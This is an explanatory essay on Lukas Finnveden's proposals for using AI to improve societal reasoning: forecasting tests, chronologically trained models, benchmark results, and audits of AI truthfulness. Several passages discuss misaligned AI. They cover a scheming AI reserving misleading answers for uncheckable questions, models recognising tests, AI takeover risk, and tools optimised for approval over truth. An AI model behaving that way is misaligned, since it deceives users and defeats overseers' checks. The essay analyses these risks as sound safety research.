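# Lukas Finnveden's "Project Ideas: Epistemics": using AI to improve how society reasons

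## The document and its case for acting early

*Project ideas: Epistemics* is a list of projects for making artificial intelligence help people reach true beliefs, and for keeping it from persuading them of false ones. Lukas Finnveden published it on 3 January 2024, while he was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions form beliefs, and how reliably they reach true ones. It covers both a parliament's use of expert evidence and a voter's choice of news. Finnveden thanks Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, for many of the ideas.

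"Project Ideas: Epistemics" is one of four lists in the series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), hosted by the research organisation Forethought. Transformative AI is AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating almost all economically relevant work. To qualify for the series, a project must be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, and its main aim must be something other than controlling AI or aligning it (making it pursue what people intend). Most of the projects would be worth doing even if aligned AI were certain. The other lists cover government during explosive growth, the rights of digital minds, and, in one list, backup plans for misaligned AI and ways to make AI cooperative.

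The first of the epistemics list's three parts is differential technology development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Finnveden wants AI's ability to answer important questions correctly to advance faster than its ability to invent risky technologies. He distinguishes latent capabilities from elicitation. A model's latent capabilities are the things it could do, whether or not anyone has got it to do them. Elicitation means getting a model to use the capabilities it already has for its users' purposes. Finnveden prefers work on elicitation because a hostile model could turn its latent capabilities against people.

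The middle part of the list is about getting people to use such AI and to trust each system in proportion to its reliability. The last part is about laws against bad persuasion. Finnveden acknowledges that the parts overlap, because good technology would do much to earn trust, and curbs on manipulative AI would make honest AI easier to believe. His two favourite projects are to found an organisation that starts using AI to investigate important questions, and to draft and campaign for legislation against bad persuasion.

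### What AI could do for beliefs, and to them

Finnveden thinks people could become far more confident that an AI is trying to find and report the truth than they usually are about a human being, and could then hand over hard questions more freely. A minister who asks officials whether their own programme worked has to discount the answer because the officials' careers may depend on it. Some of the added confidence in AI could come from tests that nobody can run on an official. An evaluator can ask a model the same question a thousand times, posing as a supporter of the programme in half the conversations and as an opponent in the rest, and see whether the answer changes. Finnveden adds that in some cases reaching this confidence will take significant progress on alignment. That is a large condition, since consistent answers prove little about a model that can recognise the test. One relevant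 line of research is scalable oversight, which develops methods, such as debate between AIs, to help people judge answers they could not check unaided.

Societies can agree when the evidence is overwhelming, as they now do that smoking causes lung cancer, but gathering that evidence took decades of studies. The question of whether a particular tax credit did any good will never get a hundredth of that attention. Finnveden also argues that AI would make skilled thinking so cheap that investigators could assemble overwhelming evidence on much harder questions. Cheap thinking can't replace data that nobody collected, so the gain should be largest where evidence exists but is scattered.

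Researchers can also control what an AI has read, which they cannot do with a person, so they can run proper experiments on reasoning. Finnveden suggests testing whether an AI with data only up to 2020 can predict the events of 2030, with its predictions scored against what actually happened. This is a form of past-casting, which means testing a forecaster on events that have already happened but that it has no information about. Experimenters would vary the model's architecture, its training or the rules by which several AIs confer, starting with a task that has plentiful data, such as predicting the next word of a text. They would then apply what works to forecasting.

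Finnveden expects repeated success on unseen questions to show that an AI reports honestly and investigates well. Where the evidence will never be overwhelming, he hopes experiments can at least establish which intuitions and rules of thumb predict best. The inference from accuracy to honesty is shaky, because an AI could save its misleading answers for questions nobody can check. His August 2024 follow-up, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, describes a test for this. A red team makes AIs as subtly misleading as it can, and the experimenters watch whether people who take the AIs' advice notice. If these people end up with terrible forecasts, he writes, one should assume that a scheming AI could mislead everyone else in the same way.

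The harms come from the same abilities. A model trained on its conversations with people all over the world gets more practice at persuasion than any human ever has. Finnveden expects AI to become significantly more persuasive than people. Beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what the AI's controllers want people to believe. For instance, a political campaign could use a chatbot to canvass every voter at once and describe the candidate to each one in the way that voter will like best. Finnveden would not object to asymmetric persuasion, which works much better for true claims than for false ones. In 2024 he pointed to one early test in which models did seem better at arguing for the truth.

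Personal assistants are the obvious defence against that chatbot, but they could also shut out correct views. Finnveden thinks people will likely let AI assistants select and filter what reaches them. Some will ask for protection from views they find reprehensible, even though these may be correct, and so lose the chance of ever changing their minds. Others may have little choice. A religious community, for example, might expect its members to run an obscenity filter that also removes every criticism of its doctrine. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) asks whether AIs that rationalise bad beliefs will outmatch AIs that offer good ones, and thinks a great deal of epistemic lock-in is possible within about thirty years.

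The remaining harm would happen more slowly. Until now, people and groups have needed roughly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. A factory owner who badly misunderstands her customers loses money and eventually loses the factory. If an AI makes all her decisions, she can grow rich even if her beliefs are wrong, so the pressure to think soundly disappears. Finnveden is unsure how much that pressure mattered, but finds it hard to rule out that it was important. He points out that religions have spread while positing many false beliefs, and have sometimes given the groups that held them an advantage. This harm is in some tension with his hopes, because delegating to AI would make investigation easier but would also remove the penalty for being wrong.

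### The argument for urgency

None of this yet shows that anyone should hurry. Finnveden's case for haste centres on the risk that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, takes power from humanity. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power.
2. So most of the existential risk from such an AI comes from people who make a mistake, underestimating a danger that turns out to be real.
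3. Excellent and trusted advice on how likely misalignment is would prevent some of those mistakes, and would therefore lower the risk significantly.
4. It is unclear whether AI will become able to give such advice before or after it acquires the dangerous capabilities. It may well be after, since AI learns fastest where feedback is quick.
5. It is therefore worth speeding up the advice relative to the dangers.

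Finnveden wants advice on other matters too, such as the treatment of digital minds, how nations could coordinate while AI rapidly improves itself, and what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap. But his case rests mainly on the risk of AI takeover. In August 2024 he wrote that his own probability of a takeover would "more than halve" if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. ("Well-calibrated" means that things to which someone gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) He called such disasters "unforced errors" and thought that most of the risk of human extinction was of the same kind. The halving is a personal judgement, and he offers no calculation for it.

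A critic should question steps 2 and 3, which assume that people who understood the danger would act on it. A company or state in a race might understand the danger and carry on for fear of its rival. Finnveden names races as another significant reason for his worry, particularly races whose participants see the gap between winning and losing as comparable to the gap between losing and an AI takeover. He expects that a state that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop races at home, and he is moderately optimistic about races between states if everyone involved put the chance at 20% or more. So the argument depends on the belief being widely shared, not just held by one well-informed government. The word "trusted" in step 3 matters for the same reason, because correct advice would not stop a race if half the parties dismissed it.

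The objection he takes most seriously is that later AI can solve these problems, so that there is little sense in spending scarce human effort on them now. His fullest answer is in a *memo on some neglected topics* that he wrote in 2023 for a meeting about community-building in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He calls the objection "pretty good" and gives five reasons for not finding it decisive:

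- A problem may turn up before the AI that could solve it. Strong persuasion could arrive before AI gets good at devising defences against persuasion.
- Some actions take time however good the advice is. The world's nations might be unable to agree on a form of global governance in under a month, even with an excellent AI adviser.
- Those who speak early may get more of a hearing.
- Expectations affect conduct now. People who believe that a broadly acceptable outcome is available may join a coalition to secure it, while people with no idea what is coming may grab for power.
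- If alignment fails, there will be no trustworthy AI to do the later work, and somebody will want backup plans.

The reason about persuasion supports this list most strongly because it applies step 4 to a specific case. The reason about backup plans has little to do with epistemics. The memo acknowledges that nobody knows whether early work would achieve anything. Finnveden thought it was easy to defend the view that human deliberation going wrong, even without misalignment, puts a tenth of the future at stake. He counted fewer than ten person-years of work within effective altruism on this problem in the context of very rapid technological progress. He argued that because so little had been tried, most of the value of further work lay in finding out whether people can make progress on the problem.

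By 2026 Finnveden had partly accepted the objection. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), he and Owen Cotton-Barratt start from the expectation that AI will do more and more of the research and development itself, so that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong epistemic tools quickly. On that view, later AI solves much of the technical problem, but early human effort still matters for work that proceeds at human speed, such as gathering records of wise decisions to train on, and for influencing the order in which capabilities arrive.

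The other objection is that anyone who fears misaligned AI should not take its advice. Finnveden agrees that such a person should trust it less, but replies that its advice could be useful while serious risk remains. He describes two ways this might happen. Developers may have aligned systems at one level of ability but worry about the next level up. Or an AI may behave well in general, or on questions that people can spot-check, while developers still fear a sudden betrayal later.

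An older system that people trust helps only if it can assess its successor. Spot-checking helps less, because nobody can check in advance whether an answer about the likelihood of a takeover is right. The 2026 article acknowledges that a power-seeking AI could mislead people wherever they cannot check what it tells them, and that if developers use AIs to judge other AIs, small errors in the early judges may compound. In the discussion below *AI for AI for epistemics*, a reader asked for a plainer warning about the remaining risk. The reply was that the proposals should help at the margin, and that no known course of action would predictably give high confidence that the problem was solved.

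### Path dependence

Finnveden's other reason for urgency is that bad thinking may not correct itself in time. He worries about path dependence, where early choices shape the later outcome and are hard to reverse, and his central case is people who lock in poorly considered views. Someone with bad judgement has to use that same judgement to choose better methods, and may pick whichever method lets them keep their current opinions. The problem is worse in ethics and other parts of philosophy, which have few objective standards that could expose the mistake. Finnveden has views about which ways of deliberating he would trust, but he doubts that a person who had already gone down a bad path would share them. He also mentions that reputations take years to build, and that it is still uncertain which side of today's controversies AI will support.

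The August 2024 follow-up adds a more hopeful argument. People often choose to learn the truth when someone presents the choice clearly, so good methods can lead to better ones, while poor methods leave it unclear which changes would be improvements. Finnveden rated these arguments as plausible but less solid than the case that epistemics matter at all.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, by Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt (April 2026), builds its whole case on that loop. They cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good epistemics reinforcing itself. Their examples of bad epistemics doing the same are cults that move members into communal housing and cut them off from doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy. AI adds new loops, because later models train on what today's models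 write, including their errors, and early systems shape what users expect and so what they will pay for. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's article describes a related loop called trust lock-in, in which the early popularity of a tool or source sustains itself, so people keep relying on it even though it does not deserve their trust.

Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt concede that several forces limit how far a society's epistemics can improve or degrade. Degrading a society's beliefs takes willing helpers, and greater distortion provokes more opposition. Keeping standards high takes effort, which people neglect when all seems well. People also adapt, deceiving more subtly when epistemics improve and finding new ways to check claims when they get worse. Some uncertainty is irreducible, and people are only so suggestible. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt argue that AI weakens these constraints because automated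 labour replaces reluctant helpers, the environment changes faster than people can adapt, and closed bubbles of AI-filtered information could cut people off from outside sources of truth.

The historical cases support this less well than the mechanism does. Cults keep their members by isolating them from a larger society that believes otherwise. Forethought lists Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union among the states that distorted what people believed, but the first fell after twelve years and the second after about seventy. AI would therefore have to remove checks that have worked before to cause a lasting collapse of good sense across a whole society, and the article supports that possibility with reasoning but no measurements. Forethought suspects that the danger is lopsided. Filter bubbles could spread through workplaces faster than institutions or regulators respond, allowing bad epistemics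 to become extreme. In the article's more hopeful scenario, people routinely use tools that trace where a claim came from. Politicians respond with slippery language, but the public is still better off because provenance is hard to fake.

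## Building AI that answers important questions correctly

### Choosing what to speed up

Finnveden favours improving elicitation over latent capability, because people who make AI better at answering questions may also make it better at things they would prefer it could not do. His August 2024 follow-up for Forethought gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. The AI may form powerful hypotheses about the economy, but its developers see only projected share prices. A way to extract these hypotheses would teach people something without making the model more capable.

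Better elicitation shows developers what a model can do and therefore what risks it poses. It also lets them use the model's abilities for other work, such as supervising AIs.

Finnveden acknowledges in a footnote that developers who get more out of their models will also do AI research faster, and so produce models with greater latent capabilities. He accepts this drawback because the effect is indirect. He argues that better reasoning should prevent some of the mistakes he fears, while developers can probably build dangerous models through fairly simple scaling and tinkering, however well anyone reasons. He would also aim the work at useful, neglected tasks such as forecasting, and avoid coding.

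This reply depends on gains in forecasting staying mostly in forecasting. Forethought's follow-up gives some reason to hope they will. It contrasts "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) with "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology, robots). Builders usually get quicker feedback, can use more precise mathematical models and do more specialised work. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Finnveden grants that each of these differences has exceptions. A method for weighing contradictory news reports would do little for a chip designer, but a method that makes a model check its own reasoning would help a chip designer as much as a policy analyst. The reply is therefore a weak defence of elicitation work that improves reasoning in general, though it is a good defence of work that mainly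 helps with understanding.

By August 2024 he had also become worried that more computing power would make much of this work obsolete. The worry comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson: methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A forecasting program with a fixed, hand-written sequence of steps would probably go out of date. But a system in which some AIs write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers and others check the forecasts against the paper should get better as computing gets cheaper. He also wanted projects that industry had no strong incentive to do anyway. Teaching AI agents to carry out longer tasks would help forecasting, for example, but companies already have huge incentives to do it.

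A reader on the forum LessWrong commented on the original list, asking which epistemic tools the market would supply by itself, and noted that OpenAI's customers already value accuracy and hate made-up facts. The market did turn out to supply forecasting tools. By November 2026 several startups offered AI forecasts, and Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. A philanthropist who paid for a slightly better forecasting program would have gained a lead of perhaps half a year. Finnveden saw some value even in short-lived gains, because the people involved learn skills, and governments and AI companies can see from the results what is coming. He thought benchmarks would last longer, since a good one can inspire work for years.

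### How to test a forecaster

Forecasting comes first among the subjects on which Finnveden wants good AI advice, because knowing roughly what is likely to happen would help with every kind of risk. It is also easy to score. The basic experiment is a form of past-casting:

1. Take a model whose training data stops at a known date.
2. Ask it for the probability of events after that date whose outcomes the experimenters already know.
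3. Score the probabilities.
4. Change the method and score the new forecasts.
5. Repeat, and check the best method on questions held back from the earlier rounds.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, so for N forecasts p with outcomes o the score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

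A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.163. This beats the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 0.5, though most of the model's error came from the third event.

The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an event's real chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

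Testing a model on past events fails if the model has already seen the answer. A forecaster needs news to work from, so experimenters often let the model read articles published before the event. But websites revise their articles, and a profile of a candidate first published a month before an election may now mention that she won. Forethought's follow-up describes how Halawi and colleagues dealt with this in a 2024 forecasting system by allowing only a few websites whose dates were easy to establish, so the system could not use most of the web.

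### Models with a dated education

Finnveden wanted to go further and sort the training data by date. If a model trains on text in chronological order, each new batch covers a period later than anything it has seen, so ordinary training gives it a huge amount of forecasting practice. Its trainers could also insert explicit forecasting questions during training and score the answers. Saving copies of the model at different points would give researchers a series of forecasters, each trained only on text from before a particular date.

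It is hard, however, to tell when a web page was written. Forethought's follow-up suggests looking for the page in older crawls of the web, reading its metadata or asking an AI to guess. Dating a new page too early is the more serious error because it may reveal later events to the model, though a page that is very hard to recognise as new probably reveals little. Dating an old page too late only leaves the model with slightly less to read.

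Training a model on data in chronological order also raises problems. Developers normally shuffle their data, and nobody knew whether chronological order would damage a model's abilities or improve them by making memorisation less useful. Developers who want to train on everything several times have to balance finishing the old material first against spreading out the repetitions. A company has to choose chronological training before an expensive run begins, so Finnveden wanted small trials early. He added that if dating old text proved too difficult, it could be urgent to start dating all new text as people collect it.

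Others have since built many such models, often for other purposes, such as testing investment strategies on old news. A strategy tested on news from 2015 will look better than it should if the model was trained on later text that shows which companies did well. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released a family of chat models, each trained only on text available before its cut-off. They describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, because it measures how much someone could really have predicted at the time. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a similar series of small models, each labelled with the year its data ends.

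*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* comes closest to answering Finnveden's question about lost ability. Its researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of dated web text, and saved a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. Earlier models of this kind had lagged well behind ordinary ones, but these came close to leading open models of similar size on tests of common sense and language. That is encouraging, though models this small are poor stand-ins for the ones people would want advice from.

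Other researchers have used much earlier cut-offs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cut-off just before the First World War. It also lists several similar models, including Ranke-4B, a family built by economic historians with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest such model they knew of in April 2026.

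Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how badly it predicted the text of each one. The prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early result, and it falls short of forecasting. A model can predict a sentence about transistors badly just because the word is new, so the error doesn't show whether the model would have rated such a device as likely.

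Even this training data contained some information from after its cutoff date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. These facts may have come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or from books with wrong dates in library records. Newer AI transcribers also tend to insert modern facts into scanned pages, but models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

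Finnveden hoped to test long-range forecasting on a competent model that had seen nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300. Excluding the last three years now looks achievable for a developer with enough money and the will to do it. For the longest periods, too little text survives, so other AIs would have to write most of the training data, and they could leak later history into it because they were trained on it.

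### How well AI forecasts now

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest called FutureEval between AI programs ("bots") and professional human forecasters. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and negative scores mean that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

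| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically assigned the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −0.26, they would have assigned it more than 99% as much. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time, though this does not prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest human lead but not with one close to the lead of 2025.

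The best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Combining many bots isn't enough to help them, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters still outperformed every model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also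 the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects to the comparison. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing their old answers with AI's answers to new questions requires a statistical adjustment. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are much of what makes them good. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

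The company also says that the questions favour machines. Half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from questions about regular data series, such as share prices and temperatures, for which a machine can look up long histories. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on the market questions at 0.039 in April 2026, against 0.059 for the best AI. Cassi's July result removed the superforecasters' lead, but Good Judgment replies that some market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, are really data questions.

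Good Judgment's other suspicion is that AI forecasters copy the market. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market's current price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the same number. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers. A forecaster that repeats the market is no use to most ministers with a policy question, because they have no market to consult.

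FutureEval answers much of this criticism. Its professionals compete again each season, can see and discuss one another's forecasts, and had three days for each question in spring 2026, while Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Good Judgment praised the contest for keeping its human benchmark fresh and said that the professionals had been winning "by a large margin", but that margin has since disappeared. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind for similar reasons. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close, though he has since begun working with an AI forecasting company. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which humans and bots compete directly.

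The best AI is now about as good as the best people at forecasting questions that resolve within months. Finnveden thought conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action, would be even more useful. For example, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know what would happen if it signed or refused.

These remain largely untested. The Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026 and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark.

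An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. In Alexander's example, a bad economy may cause the opposition to win an election, and the economy may then stay bad. "If the opposition wins, the economy will probably be bad" would be an accurate forecast, even though voting for the opposition would have done no harm. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the factors that might matter and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. Researchers at the institute are testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

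Forecasts about AI have been worse than the rest. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimates going back years. This weakness is especially serious because Finnveden's argument for urgency depends on good advice about the risk of AI takeover.

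### Questions that nobody can score

Forecasts more than a year ahead provide very few results to learn from, and much of philosophy provides none. Finnveden still wants AI to help with questions such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration, or when a person should stop deliberating and settle on a view. He proposes finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known correct answers (ground truth), then applying them to questions without.

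Forethought's follow-up applies this to forecasting. AIs can learn to predict the next day's news from many examples, picking up habits that nobody can put into words. There is less data for events one to twelve months away, but experimenters can tell different systems to reason in different ways and see which do best. For events further off, they have to rely on human judgement about which reasoning is good, guided by what worked at the shorter range. Finnveden therefore wants the lessons in a form people can understand. People can think about a lesson like "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" and apply it elsewhere, which they can't do with a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for unknown reasons.

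It is unclear how far such lessons transfer. Noticing that an argument uses a word in two senses, or that its author demands more evidence from opponents than from friends, should help in ethics as much as in politics. Checking how often similar events happened in the past is one of a forecaster's best habits, but there is no such record for judging which kinds of beings have moral standing. The plan looks most promising for policy, where results can eventually be observed, and least promising for the parts of philosophy where Finnveden most fears that people will lock in bad views.

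Finnveden also suggests tools that don't need the correct answer to help people reason. An AI could learn to pass ideological Turing tests, which means stating a view so well that its supporters mistake the AI for a fellow supporter. A user could then ask what a socialist or a libertarian would think of an argument. Another tool would search a person's opinions for contradictions. Finnveden warns, crediting Fin Moorhouse, that someone who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may remove the contradictions by adopting several more.

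Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, are also relevant here. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides between them, in the hope that each AI will expose errors that most people find easier to judge than to find. Finnveden wanted researchers to test such methods on controversial subjects as well as technical ones, since the results might differ. Few people have feelings about whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw, but a judge may already have taken a side on whether an agreement with China on advanced AI would hold, and may simply reward the AI that argues for that side.

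Experiments with human judges also take longer. Researchers can test an AI on an old question by withholding the outcome, but people remember what happened. To test whether AI advice improves human forecasts, researchers have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which is why Forethought's follow-up says such studies may have to start soon.

A reader of one of Forethought's 2026 articles doubted that this approach would get far, commenting that AI advances in mathematics and coding but not where feedback is slow. Forecasting partly answers this objection, since the bots caught up with the professionals in about a year on questions that take weeks or months to resolve. But AIs can practise on thousands of those questions at once, which isn't possible with the effects of a constitution over thirty years. Finnveden's argument for acting soon also assumes that AI learns fastest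 where feedback is quick. The objection therefore supports his belief that good advice may come late, but makes his remedy less likely to work.

In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden described a further danger, which they call epistemic misalignment, in which developers optimise a tool for user satisfaction instead of truth. A company that builds a research assistant for civil servants can find out the same day whether they liked a briefing, but it may take ten years to find out whether the briefing was right. By then, the company will have trained many new versions on the civil servants' approval. A forecasting record offers some protection, because a Brier score measures accuracy regardless of whether users liked the forecast. Ethics has no such score, so developers who train an AI on moral questions have little to go on except what some group of people approves of.

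## Getting good AI advice used and trusted

In this part of the list, Finnveden aims for people to trust each AI system in proportion to its reliability, because accurate advice achieves nothing if people ignore it, and a bad adviser does more harm the more people rely on it.

### Asking people what would convince them

Finnveden suggests surveying people because it is unclear whether they will trust AI too little or too much. Researchers would write plausible stories about the future of AI advice and show them to government staff, AI researchers, and randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans. They would ask respondents how trustworthy each system in the story seemed, and whether a different training method, a good test score or a particular person's endorsement would change their answer.

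If people judge AI well, developers can concentrate on making it good, but if people trust it too readily, somebody should explain the reasons for doubt. Finnveden warns that people are bad at predicting how they would react to a roughly sketched future, especially because their reactions depend on everyone else's. For example, a voter may sincerely say that an AI's good test score would persuade him to trust it, then change his mind when his party's leaders attack the test.

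Ordinary opinion polls don't settle whether people trust AI advice. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies could develop it responsibly. But someone can distrust a company and still believe its chatbot. Estimates of use also depend on how the pollster asks. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates from 8% to 40% for the share of American adults who have used AI for election information.

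To detect over-trust, researchers have to compare what people accept with what is true. Suppose they show someone 100 answers from an assistant, and 80 are right. If she accepts 95, she has accepted at least 15 wrong answers. If she accepts only 50, she has rejected at least 30 right ones.

### Letting outsiders check

A person who distrusts a company has little reason to accept its account of its own model, so Finnveden wants outsiders to be able to judge for themselves. A model could attach a long justification to each answer. Ideally, readers could check every step, and the conclusion would follow if the steps hold. They would then need to trust the model less, just as a mathematician can check a rival's proof without trusting the rival. Finnveden thinks this ideal version may be infeasible. A forecast of a tax's effects, for instance, depends on judgements about which past cases are comparable.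 Checking also takes time and knowledge, so this method would mostly convince specialists.

Alternatively, the company could disclose how it trained the model. If training teaches a model to imitate its data, the data is the main thing to release, but it is valuable to competitors and nobody could read it all. A technique called constitutional AI reduces this problem by having the company write a short set of principles, the constitution, and use it to produce training data. The company could then publish the constitution instead of the data. It would lose little by doing so, and any citizen could read the constitution.

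But a constitution covers only part of the training. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested how well ten models predict political texts in 37 languages. The models did worse on texts from far-right and nationalist parties than on texts from social-democratic ones. Models tuned to follow instructions showed much the same pattern as untuned ones, so Lerner and Yvon attribute it to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Someone who read only the constitution would miss any slant that came from pretraining, though predicting a party's texts badly is different from misreporting its policies.

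Outsiders also need to know that the disclosures are true. Finnveden suggests outside auditors, good whistleblower policies and, for high-stakes cases such as geopolitics, technical checks on the computing used for training. Auditors need access to a company's secrets, and their findings convince only people who trust them. A whistleblower policy is easier to set up, but it works only if an insider notices the problem and is willing to report it.

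The strongest and most expensive check would be for an organisation with its own AI developers to repeat the core experiments or even an entire training run. Finnveden suggests working out what government auditors, opposition parties and allied countries would need to verify the most important claims, and then urging them to get it.

Most people will never do any of this and will have to rely on track records and endorsements. Forethought's August 2024 follow-up proposes that institutions of different political affiliations all verify claims about a central AI project, or train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether those AIs converge. A conservative who can't follow a training report could then trust a conservative institution that understands it.

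A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that fairness would be enough to earn the public's trust, arguing that half the public would see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader wanted a separate model whose training data was all public. That would satisfy people able to examine the data, but everyone else would still have to trust someone to examine it for them.

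### Measuring truthfulness

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Finnveden and colleagues proposed that auditors hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A rule against lying would be harder to apply, because lying involves an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in an AI. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release. They also warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship.

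Finnveden's August 2024 list sets out what independent evaluators should publish:

- The shares of a model's statements that they consider clearly true, debatable and clearly false.
- The results of lie-detection tests on the model.
- How far it contradicts itself in different contexts or with different audiences.
- Whether it becomes evasive, changes its tone or uses different sources when a question affects politics or its developer's business.
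- Whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to the model about related subjects.

The experiment with people could expose a model that misleads them using only true statements. Evasiveness is much easier to measure. A hypothetical audit asks a model 200 factual questions whose answers are awkward for Party A and 200 whose answers are awkward for Party B. The model gives straight answers to 184 of the Party A questions (92%) but only 156 of the Party B questions (78%). The gap is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 21), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

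The auditor would still have to show that both sets of questions were equally hard and that the evidence was equally settled. The developer could also close the gap by making the model dodge more questions about Party A, so the auditor should publish both rates as well as the gap.

Companies already run tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic gives Claude prompts from opposing viewpoints and checks whether it responds to each with equal depth and care. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The company has published the method and data so others can repeat the test.

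The result depends partly on the grader, which is itself an AI. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts from an earlier round. The graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user asked.

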